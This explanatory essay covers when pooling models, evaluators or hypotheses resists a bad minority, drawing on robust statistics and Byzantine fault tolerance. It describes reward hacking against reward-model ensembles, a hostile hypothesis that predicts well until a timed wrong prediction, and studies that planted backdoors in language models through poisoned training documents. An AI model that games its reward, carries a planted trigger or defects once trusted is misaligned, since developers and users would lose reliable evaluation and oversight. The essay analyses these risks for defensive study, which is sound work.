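# When averaging over many hypotheses is safe and when a minority takes control

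## The argument that good cases outweigh bad ones

Aggregation means combining several fallible judgements into one. Juries vote, scientists average repeated measurements, and machine learning engineers often train several models on the same task and pool their outputs. People do this because a group often makes fewer mistakes than its typical member. Several proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on the same effect. They pool many evaluators, hypotheses or arguments, some of which will be bad, on the assumption that the good ones will determine the result.

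Suppose a pool has J members, which could be hypotheses, evaluators, data points, models or voters. Each member produces an output and has a weight, the weights add up to one, and an aggregation rule combines the outputs into a single output. The argument is that most of the weight is on members that are roughly right, so the pooled output is roughly right, whatever the other members do. That inference is contested, and whether it holds depends on the rule, how the members' errors relate to each other, and whether anyone is looking for cases where the pool fails.

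How much an outlier affects the result depends on the rule used. Suppose five members score an answer 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by five, which is 6. The median is the middle score when they are sorted, which is 5. The minimum is the lowest score, 4. In a vote, members choose between options, and the option with the most votes wins. A weighted mean multiplies each score by its member's weight before adding, so some members count for more.

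When the members are hypotheses, the weights usually come from Bayesian statistics. The prior is a hypothesis's probability before the data come in, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. For example, one hypothesis might be that a coin is fair and another that it lands heads 90% of the time, each with a prior of one half. After three heads in a row, the posterior of the biased-coin hypothesis is about 85%, because three heads are much more likely under that hypothesis. A Bayesian mixture then predicts the next toss by averaging the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posteriors, which gives an 84% chance of heads.

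Reward models are the most practical case. A reward model scores an AI system's outputs as human raters would, and developers use the scores to train another model or select among its outputs. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) combined five reward models at a time, on the assumption that "different models will have different errors". If one model scored a bad output too highly, the others' lower scores would then outweigh it.

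Oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, can average over a prior. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to train a predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements about the world. Acting on that posterior is safe only if the hypotheses with the most weight are sound. Tamsin Leake's alignment plan QACI depends on this even more starkly. It weighs hypotheses about the world by their simplicity, searches each for the place where a user once answered a question, and computes what that user would have answered to a different one. Most attempts to find the place will return garbage, and *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* expresses the hope that the working ones will "tend to beat the overall noise of the failing cases".

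Debate is a less obvious example. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue before a human judge, based on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The members here are arguments, and the judge aggregates them without averaging. One sound rebuttal has to beat however many misleading points the other side can make.

### Why independent errors cancel

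Suppose each of the J members estimates the same quantity, and each estimate is the truth plus an error. The errors average out to zero in the long run, but any single one can be large. Their size is usually measured by the variance, σ², which is the average squared error. Its square root σ, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical error. When the errors are independent, knowing that one member overestimated doesn't help predict another member's error, so the sum tends to include both overestimates and underestimates, which largely cancel.

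Correlation measures how far the members depart from this. It runs from 0, where errors are unrelated, to 1, where all members make the same error (it can also be negative, if members tend to err in opposite directions). Write r for the average correlation between pairs of members, and suppose all members are equally noisy. The variance of the sum of their errors has J terms of size σ², one for each member, and J(J−1) terms of size rσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing the sum by J to get the mean divides the variance by J², and leaves

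variance of the mean = σ² × (1/J + r(J−1)/J).

As members join, the 1/J part shrinks and the other part approaches r. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits each error into a component that all members share and a component specific to each member. This explains the pattern, because averaging divides the variance of the specific component by J but does not change the shared component.

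It is often easier to think in terms of an effective number of votes, the number of independent members that would give the same precision as the correlated panel. Setting σ² divided by that number equal to the variance above gives

effective votes = J / (1 + (J−1)r).

With 100 members and r = 0, the variance falls to a hundredth and the typical error to a tenth, so if each member is off by about 10 points, their mean is off by about 1. With r = 0.25, the same 100 members amount to 3.9 effective votes, and their mean is still off by about 5 points. Adding more members hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 4 here.

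| Average correlation r | 9 members | 100 members | 1,000 members | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this type for reward models. Suppose a developer averages n reward models and finds the language model that best satisfies the average score, less a penalty for straying from the original model. The gap in true quality between that model's outputs and those a perfect reward model would have produced shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But the proof assumes that the reward models are drawn independently from one distribution and that their scores are right on average for every output. The paper leaves systematic bias to future work, which is a large omission because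 reward models that learn from the same raters can easily pick up the same quirks.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic result on voting in 1785. A group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to choose correctly by majority vote, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, a larger group does worse.

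When two voters join an odd-sized group, they can change the outcome only if the existing majority leads by one vote. They correct a wrong majority if both vote correctly, and they overturn a correct majority if both vote wrongly. The probabilities of these two changes are in the ratio p to 1−p, where p is each voter's probability of being correct, so adding pairs of voters makes a correct outcome more likely exactly when p exceeds one half.

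If nine independent judges are each right 68% of the time, their majority is right about 87% of the time. With three such judges, the majority is right about 76% of the time. If the nine judges are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 27% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them.

This result depends on independence more than it may seem to. The nine judges could still average 68% accuracy if each were right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and only 20% of the time on the rest, which are trick questions. Even if the judges err independently within each kind of question, the majority is now right about 79% of the time instead of 87%. Adding judges cannot raise this above 80%, because a larger panel is more likely to get the trick questions wrong. The correlation between two judges is about 0.26, which reduces the nine to fewer than three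 effective votes.

Philosophers who study the theorem have raised much the same difficulty. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors in a courtroom all respond to one body of evidence, so their votes are not independent given the facts of the case. If the evidence misleads everyone who reads it competently in one trial out of ten, a jury of any size will be wrong in about a tenth of trials. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that the two premises, independence and competence, are in tension. In the example of the trick questions, sorting the questions by kind restores independence but exposes a kind on which the voters are worse than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann regard the infallibility of huge groups as an artifact of unjustified premises, but they defend the more modest conclusion that larger groups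 are more reliable.

Irving and colleagues worry that the human judge of a debate may believe whatever fits the judge's existing opinions, and they list a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges as one possible remedy. The vote would help against prejudices that differ from judge to judge, but it would do nothing about a prejudice that most of the judges hold, or would make matters slightly worse.

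Correlation also makes unanimity weaker evidence that a panel is right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that a panel of 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, has a correct majority in more than 99.999% of cases but splits with at least two advisers on each side about 61% of the time. Some dissent is therefore normal in a good panel. When the advisers all agree, the user can't tell from that alone whether they are all right or all wrong. Nine independent judges, each right 68% of the time, would all be wrong together on about one question in 28,000. With the trick questions, that rises to about one in 37. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine language models with roughly 68% accuracy and counted 51 questions in 1,000 that all nine got wrong.

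### Four ways a minority can prevail

A small minority of the hypotheses can decide the output through one extreme value, a shared error, search pressure or a timed error. These problems need different remedies, some of which conflict.

The simplest way for a minority to control an average is through an extreme value. Suppose ten reward models score a worthless answer, and nine correctly give it 2 points while one gives it 100. The mean is 11.8, so the answer beats a decent rival that all ten score at 8. The median is still 2. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) make this objection to the mean in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, noting that a model in training can exploit a single member that overrates an output. They also tested the minimum, which resists overrating as long as at least one member does not overrate the output. But if nine members rightly score a good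 answer at 8 and one broken member scores it at −100, the minimum is −100, so a single member can veto any answer. The share of bad members a rule can survive, called its breakdown point, therefore depends on the rule and on whether the bad members score too high or too low.

Weighted averages have the same problem, even when the bad hypotheses have small weights. A hypothesis with a weight of one in a thousand that reports a value of a million adds 1,000 to the average. The QACI sketch addresses this by clamping every reported value to a fixed range before averaging. If that range runs from 0 to 1, the same hypothesis can add at most 0.001. Clamping limits each hypothesis's influence to its own weight, but it doesn't help if the bad hypotheses together hold a lot of weight. The sketch raises the possibility that adversarial intelligences could occupy most of the simple places where its procedure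 looks for answers, which is one form of the worry that hostile hypotheses might dominate a simplicity prior.

Shared errors can make a majority wrong even without extreme values. If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If 21 of them instead always vote together for the wrong option, while the other 80 stay independent and 60% accurate, the majority is right only about 29% of the time. The bloc wins whenever 30 or more of the 80 err, and on average 32 do.

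When every member of an ensemble makes the same error, the rule for combining their scores makes no difference. Suppose five reward models each add 4 points to a long-winded answer that deserves 3. The mean, the median and the minimum are all 7. Eisenstein and colleagues show a real case in which every member of an ensemble gave a positive score to a wordy reply that did not answer the user. A developer also cannot detect the problem by checking whether the members disagree. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot distinguish an answer worth 7 that every member scores correctly from an answer worth 3 that every member overrates by 4. Telling them apart requires outside evidence of quality or a further assumption about the errors.

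Searching for the highest-scoring output makes rare scoring errors common. Suppose a pooled score is accurate on 999 of every 1,000 outputs and gives top marks to the remaining one, which is bad. Someone who picks one output at random will get a bad one 0.1% of the time. An optimiser that generates 1,000 outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one will get a bad one about 63% of the time, and with 5,000 outputs about 99% of the time. The pool's members are the same in each case, but the optimiser searches more outputs and keeps the one the pool overrates most.

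For errors without such sharp spikes, the damage grows more slowly. Afrin and Shihab show that when a search picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, the expected overstatement of the winner's score is at most the standard deviation of the pooled error times √(2 log K), plus any constant offset in the scores. The bound requires that very large errors be about as rare as under a bell curve, or rarer. Diversity among the members therefore protects against this overstatement. If the 100 members from earlier are each off by about 10 points, a search over 1,000 candidates could inflate the winner's score on average by up to 3.7 points if their errors are independent, and by up to 19 points if r = 0.25.

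The bound assumes that the kind of errors stays the same during the search, but training against the score can easily change it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the average verdict of four evaluators at first became more accurate at mathematics problems. With longer training, its accuracy fell while the average verdict kept rising. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a related drift towards overrated candidates in models that control robots as the number of candidates grows. Choosing at random among the high scorers, instead of always taking the top one, helped only modestly.

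Timed errors are the hardest to see in advance, because the hypothesis that makes them has a good record until the moment it matters. Suppose a Bayesian mixture gives a prior weight of 5% to a hostile hypothesis, which predicts well until a wrong prediction would serve some agent's goal. On each of 50 routine cases, the hostile hypothesis assigns the true outcome a probability of 99%, while the honest hypotheses, which have the other 95% of the weight, assign it 90%. Ordinary Bayesian updating then raises the hostile hypothesis's weight to about 86%, so what began as a 5% minority now controls the mixture. On case 51, it assigns the true outcome a probability of 1%. The honest hypotheses still assign 90%, but the mixture assigns only 13%.

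The example depends on the honest hypotheses predicting worse than the hostile one. If the pool had also contained a true hypothesis with a prior of 20% and the same 99% record, the hostile hypothesis's weight could not have exceeded one fifth, because the ratio between the weights of two hypotheses stays the same when they predict equally well. This is one reason so many guarantees for Bayesian prediction assume realizability, the condition that the pool contains the true hypothesis.

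The harm from a timed error depends on the stakes. After case 51, the hostile hypothesis drops from 86% of the weight to about 6%, so if no single case matters much, the pool has lost very little by the time the error is corrected. But if each of the first 50 cases was worth 1 unit and case 51 was worth 1,000, the correction comes after a loss twenty times the combined value of the first 50 cases.

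## How large a bad share different averages can survive

Extreme values are the best understood of these problems. Statisticians have studied them since the 1960s in a field called robust statistics, and can often prove exactly how many bad values a rule tolerates.

Much of the field builds on Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964). In Huber's contamination model, a share e of the data can come from anywhere, and the rest comes from a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve. The statistician wants to estimate the centre of the good part without knowing which values belong to it. With 1,000 values and e = 10%, about 100 are bad, and these might be typing errors or values chosen by an opponent. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses a harsher version, in which the opponent inspects the whole sample and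 replaces up to a share e of it with any values.

A rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad values that can move its output arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005) trace the idea to Frank Hampel's 1968 work, and the simpler version for finite samples to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. Some texts define it as the largest share that a rule tolerates, which is smaller by one data point.

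### The mean and the median on one list

The nine scores 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8 have a mean and median of 5. If the 8 becomes 1,000, the mean rises to about 115 and the median stays at 5.

An opponent who controls that one score can set the mean to any value T. The other eight scores add up to 37, so the opponent enters 9T − 37. In a sample of a million values, the opponent has to enter a larger number but still needs to control only one value. The mean's breakdown point is therefore 1/n for n values, which approaches zero as the sample grows.

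The opponent can push the median up most by replacing the lowest scores. Changing 2, 3, 4 and 4 to 1,000 leaves 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8 at the bottom of the sorted list, so the median becomes 8. That is a large error, but 8 is still an honest score, and no choice of four bad values can push the median above it. A fifth bad value leaves only four honest ones, which lets the opponent set the median. The median therefore stays within the range of the honest scores as long as fewer than half the values are bad.

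The MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) extend this to every position in a sorted list. A rule that picks the value at a given position tolerates as many bad values as there are positions on whichever side of it has fewer. The third-lowest of nine scores tolerates two, and the minimum and maximum tolerate none.

The same notes prove that the median's limit of one half applies to every rule that moves with the data, meaning that adding 10 to each value adds 10 to the result. Suppose five values lie near 5 and five others form the same pattern near 1,005. Either group could be the genuine one. A rule that tolerated five bad values would have to answer near 5 in one case and near 1,005 in the other, but the list is the same in both cases, so it can't. (This also assumes that everyone receives the same list. Voting protocols in which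 a faulty member can tell different members different things often tolerate less.)

The theorem doesn't apply to rules whose output has a fixed range. A pooled probability always lies between 0 and 1, so it can't move arbitrarily far and, by this definition, never breaks down. But moving it from 0.01 to 0.99 can still be disastrous. For probabilities and clamped scores, it is more useful to ask how far a given bad share can move the result.

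### How far a median shifts before it breaks

Suppose the good values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and an opponent puts all the bad values far above them. The median has half of all the data below it. Everything below it is good, and good values make up 1 − e of the data, so the fraction of good values below the median is

1 / (2(1 − e)).

Suppose a share e of the values is bad and all of them lie above the good ones. The median then has a fraction 0.5/(1 − e) of the good values below it. With no bad values, this fraction is one half, so the median is at the true centre. With e = 10%, it is 55.6%, and the median is 0.14σ too high if the good values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

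| Bad share | Largest shift of the median |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01σ |
| 10% | 0.14σ |
| 20% | 0.32σ |
| 30% | 0.57σ |
| 40% | 0.97σ |
| 49% | 2.06σ |

Po-Ling Loh's lecture notes, *Short course on robust statistics* (2025), show that no rule whose result shifts by the same amount as the data has a smaller worst-case error than the median. Collecting more data doesn't remove the error that hostile members cause. The mean of a million independent honest members, each off by about 10 points, is off by about 0.01 points. But if 10% of the members are hostile, the median can be off by 1.4 points no matter how many members join.

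Diakonikolas and Kane explain why some error always remains. Two bell curves with slightly different centres overlap almost entirely. The opponent can add to each curve the small part that only the other one has, which makes the two contaminated distributions identical. No one could then tell which centre is the true one, even from an infinite sample.

The median is also less precise than the mean on clean bell-curve data. Its variance is π/2 times that of the mean, so the median of 100 values is about as precise as the mean of 64. Huber proposed a family of rules between the two. Near the centre, each value pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance, as it does for the mean, but beyond a cutoff the pull stays constant. With a cutoff of 3 in the list above, the 1,000 pulls no harder than the 8 did, so the estimate stays at 5.

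### Trimmed means and medians of means

A trimmed mean sorts the values, deletes a fixed number from each end and averages the rest. It tolerates as many bad values as it deletes from each end. In the list with one bad value (2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 1,000), deleting one value from each end leaves seven values that add up to 35, so the result is 5. If the opponent also changes the 7 to 1,000, one of the two bad values remains after trimming and the result rises to about 147.

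The median of means splits the values into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. Suppose the groups are (2, 6, 7), (3, 5, 1,000) and (4, 4, 6). Their means are 5, 336 and about 4.7, and the median of the three is 5. The bad value, 1,000, distorts only its own group's mean. A second value like it in another group would distort two of the three means, and therefore the median.

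| Rule | One bad value (8 → 1,000) | Two bad values (7, 8 → 1,000) | Bad values tolerated out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 115 | 226 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, one off each end | 5 | 147 | 1 |
| Median of means, three groups | 5 | 336 | 1 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The median of means is the ordinary median when each group holds one value and the ordinary mean when a single group holds them all, and group sizes in between are a compromise. With groups of ten, an opponent can control the result by spoiling one value in half of the groups, which is 5% of the data. People mostly use the median of means when the good data contain an occasional enormous value, as insurance claims do, that would make an ordinary average vary greatly from sample to sample.

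The accuracy of these rules depends on how often good values lie far from the centre. If they do so no more often than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a trimmed mean's worst-case error is of order σe√log(1/e), where e is the share of the data that is bad. When that share is 1%, the error is about 0.02σ. If the statistician knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ, the error can be of order σ√e, or about 0.1σ for the same share.

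The larger figure arises because good data can include a few distant values. A distribution with standard deviation σ can have a share e of its values at a distance of σ/√e from the rest, and those values contribute σ√e to its mean. For σ = 10 and e = 1%, one value in a hundred lies 100 away, and these values move the mean by 1. An opponent can delete such values from data that had them or insert them into data that didn't, and the statistician can't tell which has happened.

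### Why many dimensions are harder

Members often output many numbers, such as scores on hundreds of criteria or proposed changes to a network's weights. The obvious way to extend the median is to take it separately for each number, or coordinate. With 10% bad data, every coordinate can be off by 0.14σ. By Pythagoras, the result can then be 0.14σ × √d from the true centre for d coordinates, which is 1.4σ for 100 coordinates and 14σ for 10,000.

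Throwing out distant points doesn't solve this. If each of 10,000 coordinates has a standard deviation of 1, a typical good point is about 100 from the centre, because the deviations add up across coordinates. An opponent can place 10% of the points at that distance, all in one direction. None of them is unusually far out, but together they shift the mean by 10. *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* (Donoho and Gasko, 1992) shows that several rules that reject apparent outliers and average the rest have breakdown points of at most 1/(d + 1) in d dimensions, which is less than 1% when d is 100.

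Statisticians already knew that the Tukey median, which in effect checks the median in every possible direction, avoids the √d problem. But computing it becomes infeasible as the number of dimensions grows. In 2016, Diakonikolas, Kane and four co-authors, and separately Lai, Rao and Vempala, published the first efficient methods that avoid the problem.

The method that people mostly use in practice is filtering. It relies on the fact that bad points can't shift the mean far without also stretching the data. For a share e of the points to shift the mean by δ, those points must lie about δ/e away on average in the direction of the shift. That adds roughly δ²/e to the variance in that direction. In the example above, this is about 1,000, against 1 for good data. The filter works as follows:

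1. Compute the mean and find the direction in which the points vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is about what good data would have, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, remove the points that lie further out in that direction than good data should, and return to step 1.

Step 3 also removes some good points. In the basic version for bell-curve data, the proof guarantees that at least two thirds of the removed points are bad, so each round leaves the data cleaner. Bad points scattered in random directions may survive every round, but their effects on the mean largely cancel. The final error is of order σe√log(1/e), the same as for a trimmed mean in one dimension, however many coordinates there are. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) cut the number of samples the method needs and showed that it works under much weaker assumptions about the good data. The filter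 can exceed Donoho and Gasko's limit because its user supplies a bound on how widely the good data spread.

### When most of the data are bad

None of these rules is safe once bad values are in the majority. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) covers the case where only a share α of the data is good and α may be far below one half. In this case, a list-decodable method returns a short list of candidates instead of a single result, and guarantees that at least one is accurate.

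Suppose 20% of the points are good. The opponent can use the other 80% to build four imitations, each as large and tidy as the real cluster. No method can identify the real cluster from the data alone, but a method can report all five centres. In general, if a share α of the points is good, each plausible candidate needs the support of about that share of the data, so the list has only about 1/α entries. Bad points that resemble the good ones shift the real cluster's centre only slightly, while those that differ a lot form separate clusters. The error of the best candidate is about σ/√α, up to logarithmic factors, which is roughly 2σ with 20% good data and 10σ with 1%.

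A little trusted data can then settle the choice. Charikar and colleagues estimate that picking among m candidates takes on the order of log(m) verified points, so going from 10 candidates to 100 only doubles the number of checks. So few are needed because each verified point gives a wrong candidate another chance to fit badly, and the probability that a wrong one still looks best falls exponentially with the number of points. Even if most evaluators in a pool are suspect, a few carefully checked cases could be enough to find the sound ones.

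But trusted data can help pick out the right candidate only if the candidates differ on the cases that someone checks. The theory assumes that those cases come from the same distribution as the rest of the good data, so trusted data offers little protection against an error timed to appear only on unchecked cases.

### Random label noise and poisoned documents

A neural network also pools its training examples, in a loose sense, and early results suggested that it could tolerate a very large share of bad ones. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11 labels in 101 were correct, where chance alone would give about 10. The best network still reached 91% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. With 10 random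 labels per correct one, a network that sorted small colour photographs into ten classes reached 85%.

This is consistent with the limit of one half, because random labels are far from the worst case. The wrong labels are spread over nine digits, so each wrong digit is slightly less common than the right one, and the network can learn whichever label is most common. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a matching result that certain networks, given enough data, can tolerate any error rate below (K − 1)/K when there are K classes and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. For ten digits that threshold is 90%, just above the error rate of about 89% in the 100-to-1 experiment.

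Rolnick and colleagues also biased the noise towards particular wrong labels. Networks still did well as long as the correct label stayed the most common by a small margin, but accuracy fell once one wrong label became about as common as the correct one. Rolnick and colleagues assume that no opponent chooses the labels. An opponent who always labels a 3 as an 8 would need to control only slightly more than half of the labels for 3s to make a network learn the wrong answer, and human raters who share a misconception could have the same effect without intending to.

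Noise also raises the amount of good data a network needs. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to try to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger phrase. The intended behaviour here was to produce gibberish after the trigger.

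The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Larger models train on more text, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well even though the share fell more than twentyfold. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant, where raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. If 250 documents are enough at any scale, a bound on the overall bad share gives little reassurance, because even a tiny share of a huge corpus is a lot of documents.

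The label noise and poisoning results are consistent if we count the bad share separately for each kind of input. Some images of a 3 have random labels, but the correct label is still the most common. For text that contains a rare trigger phrase, almost all the evidence about what should come next is in the poisoned documents, so the bad share is close to 100%, and adding clean text without the phrase doesn't reduce it. Souly and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, and they point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset dilution. But in their other experiments, which planted different behaviours, models mostly behaved normally when the text contained no trigger or only a similar phrase, as we would expect if the damage is limited to text with the trigger.

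The finding comes from simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, as Anthropic stresses in its own summary. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors, and the team didn't test whether any of them survive the safety training that commercial models go through. The count of 250 also refers to documents that end up in the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that developers' data collection and filtering would let through so little planted text that an outsider would need between 100,000 and a million attempts, though it describes this as feasible with automation.

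Planting more complex behaviour seems to take more than 250 poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful action in models that operate a computer, then gave the models the usual later training on clean data. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned and the trigger was ordinary text, the largest model (4 billion parameters) took the action at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests, and the smallest (600 million) did so on 13.1%.

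They also tried lower shares with a rarer trigger, in single training runs of the largest model. The attack succeeded on 20.0% of requests at a share of 0.1%, and on 1.4% at 0.0005%. That lowest share was still 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor. Since every model trained on the same amount of text, the count and the share fell together, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them mattered.

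A model's general quality does depend on the overall bad share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models predict clean text as the poisoned share e of their training data rises. The damage grew roughly as a power of e, with an exponent that wasn't a whole number. They prove that if the training objective depends smoothly on e, the exponent should generally be 2, so that a hundredth of the poison does a ten-thousandth of the damage. In a simplified model where rare examples carry much of the signal, the exponent can be as low as one half, so that a hundredth of the poison still does a tenth of the damage.

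### The price of robustness

Robust rules need information that the data can't supply. Someone who trims 5% from each end can still have bad values left in the average if 6% of the values are bad and all lie on one side. Someone who trims 25% from each end to be safe throws away half the sample. The filter similarly needs an estimate of how much variance good data should have before it can be used to identify suspicious variance.

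Diakonikolas and Kane show that some assumption about the good data is unavoidable. For example, the mean could be the only value that ever occurs more than once, making up a share e of the data. In a clean sample, one can find the mean by looking for the repeated value. But an opponent who may replace a share e of the data can remove every copy, leaving a sample that contains no information about the mean.

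Robust rules can also discard a minority that is right. Suppose nine forecasters estimate the chance of a flood. Seven say 2%, and two who have seen the water level upstream say 60%. The median is 2% and the mean is about 15%. The median would be the same if the two were lying, because it depends only on the order of the numbers and not on the reasons behind them.

In the simplified model that Halder and colleagues study, capping the influence of extreme training examples limits the effect of poisoned data but also loses some of the signal from rare good examples. Rolnick and colleagues note that methods for cleaning labels often struggle to tell mislabelled examples from difficult ones, so cleaning may delete correct labels on unusual cases.

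## How many faulty participants a voting protocol can tolerate

The median tolerates any share of faulty votes below one half, but only if everyone takes the median of the same list. Without a trusted central tally, each member has to collect the votes itself, and a faulty member can send different votes to different members. Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it may misbehave in this or any other way. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), which proves that more than two thirds of the members must be honest to guarantee agreement when messages are unsigned.

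In the problem, generals surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order, attack or retreat, to several lieutenants. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander gave. A group vote reduces to this problem, because each member can take a turn as commander and send out its vote. Once every honest member has the same list of votes, they can apply the same majority rule to it.

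### Three generals and one traitor

Suppose a loyal commander orders two lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because the loyal commander ordered it.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports an order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 follows the commander's order over Lieutenant 1's report and retreats. The two loyal lieutenants have done different things. Further rounds of messages don't help if the traitor lies consistently.

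The same limit applies to larger groups. If some procedure let six generals cope with two traitors, three generals could run it by each playing two of the six. One traitor among the three would play only two of the six, so the procedure would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible. In general, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues show that this holds even if the generals only need to attack at roughly the same time.

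Four generals, one commander and three lieutenants, can cope with one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order it received, then follows the majority of its three reports. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants pass on what they heard, so they have the same three reports and reach the same decision. With more traitors, the lieutenants also have to pass on what others told them, and the protocol takes f + 1 rounds for f traitors. With ten generals, three of them traitors, the last round alone takes 3,024 messages.

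Signatures that no one can forge make agreement much easier, because a lieutenant can no longer invent an order. A treacherous commander can still sign two conflicting orders, but when the lieutenants exchange them, both see the contradiction and fall back on the same default. Loyal generals can then agree however many traitors there are. But this only ensures that they all count the same votes, so the traitors still win if they are a majority of the voters.

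### Why two quorums must overlap

The signed-message result assumes that the generals know how long to wait for a message. On the internet, a silent member could be faulty or just slow. Castro and Liskov (1999) explain in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* why this uncertainty brings back the requirement of 3f + 1 members, even with signatures.

Suppose n members vote and up to f are faulty. The faulty ones may never reply, so the others must be able to decide after n − f replies. But the f missing members might be honest but slow, in which case f of the replies came from faulty members. The n − 2f honest replies outnumber the f faulty ones only if n is at least 3f + 1.

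In a group of 3f + 1 members, a decision needs the approval of 2f + 1 members, called a quorum. Two quorums have 4f + 2 members in total, counting shared members twice, so they must share at least f + 1. At most f of these are faulty, so at least one is honest. Honest members never approve two conflicting decisions, so two conflicting decisions can't both get a quorum.

Suppose a protocol has four members, A, B, C and D, one of which may be faulty, and a quorum is three. For A, B and C to approve one decision and B, C and D to approve a conflicting one, both B and C would have to approve both. A faulty B could do that, but C would approve only one, so both cannot pass. With three members and a quorum of two, a faulty B could approve one decision with A and a conflicting one with C. Requiring all three to approve would let one silent member block every decision.

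Castro and Liskov used this principle to build a file system that ran only 3% slower than a standard one that kept no copies. Late messages can't make its honest members disagree, but the system makes progress only if the delays don't keep growing.

### Agreement on numbers

Members that estimate a quantity may not need identical answers. In *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1985) require only that the honest members' answers end up within a chosen distance of each other and within the range of those members' starting values.

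In each round, every member sends its current value to all the others. Each member discards the f highest and f lowest values it has, keeps the lowest remaining value and every f-th one after it, and averages those. Any faulty value that remains must lie within the range of the honest values.

Suppose three honest members start at 10, 12 and 20, and a fourth, faulty member sends them 0, 100 and 14. The member at 10 sees 0, 10, 12 and 20, discards 0 and 20, and moves to 11. The member at 12 sees 10, 12, 20 and 100 and moves to 16. The member at 20 sees 10, 12, 14 and 20 and moves to 13. The range of honest values has shrunk from 10 to 5, even though the faulty member sent each of them a different number. With at least 3f + 1 members, the range at least halves every round, so ten rounds bring it below 0.01.

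If messages can take any length of time, the algorithm needs more than five times as many members as faulty ones. Members can then agree to within a small difference, even though a well-known theorem rules out guaranteed exact agreement in such a network if even one member may fail.

### Faulty workers in distributed training

Developers often train a model on many machines at once. In the simplest arrangement, a server sends the current model to n workers, and each worker uses its own data to compute a gradient. A gradient is a list of numbers giving the direction in which to change each parameter. The server averages the gradients and updates the model. One faulty worker can move this average anywhere, as with any mean.

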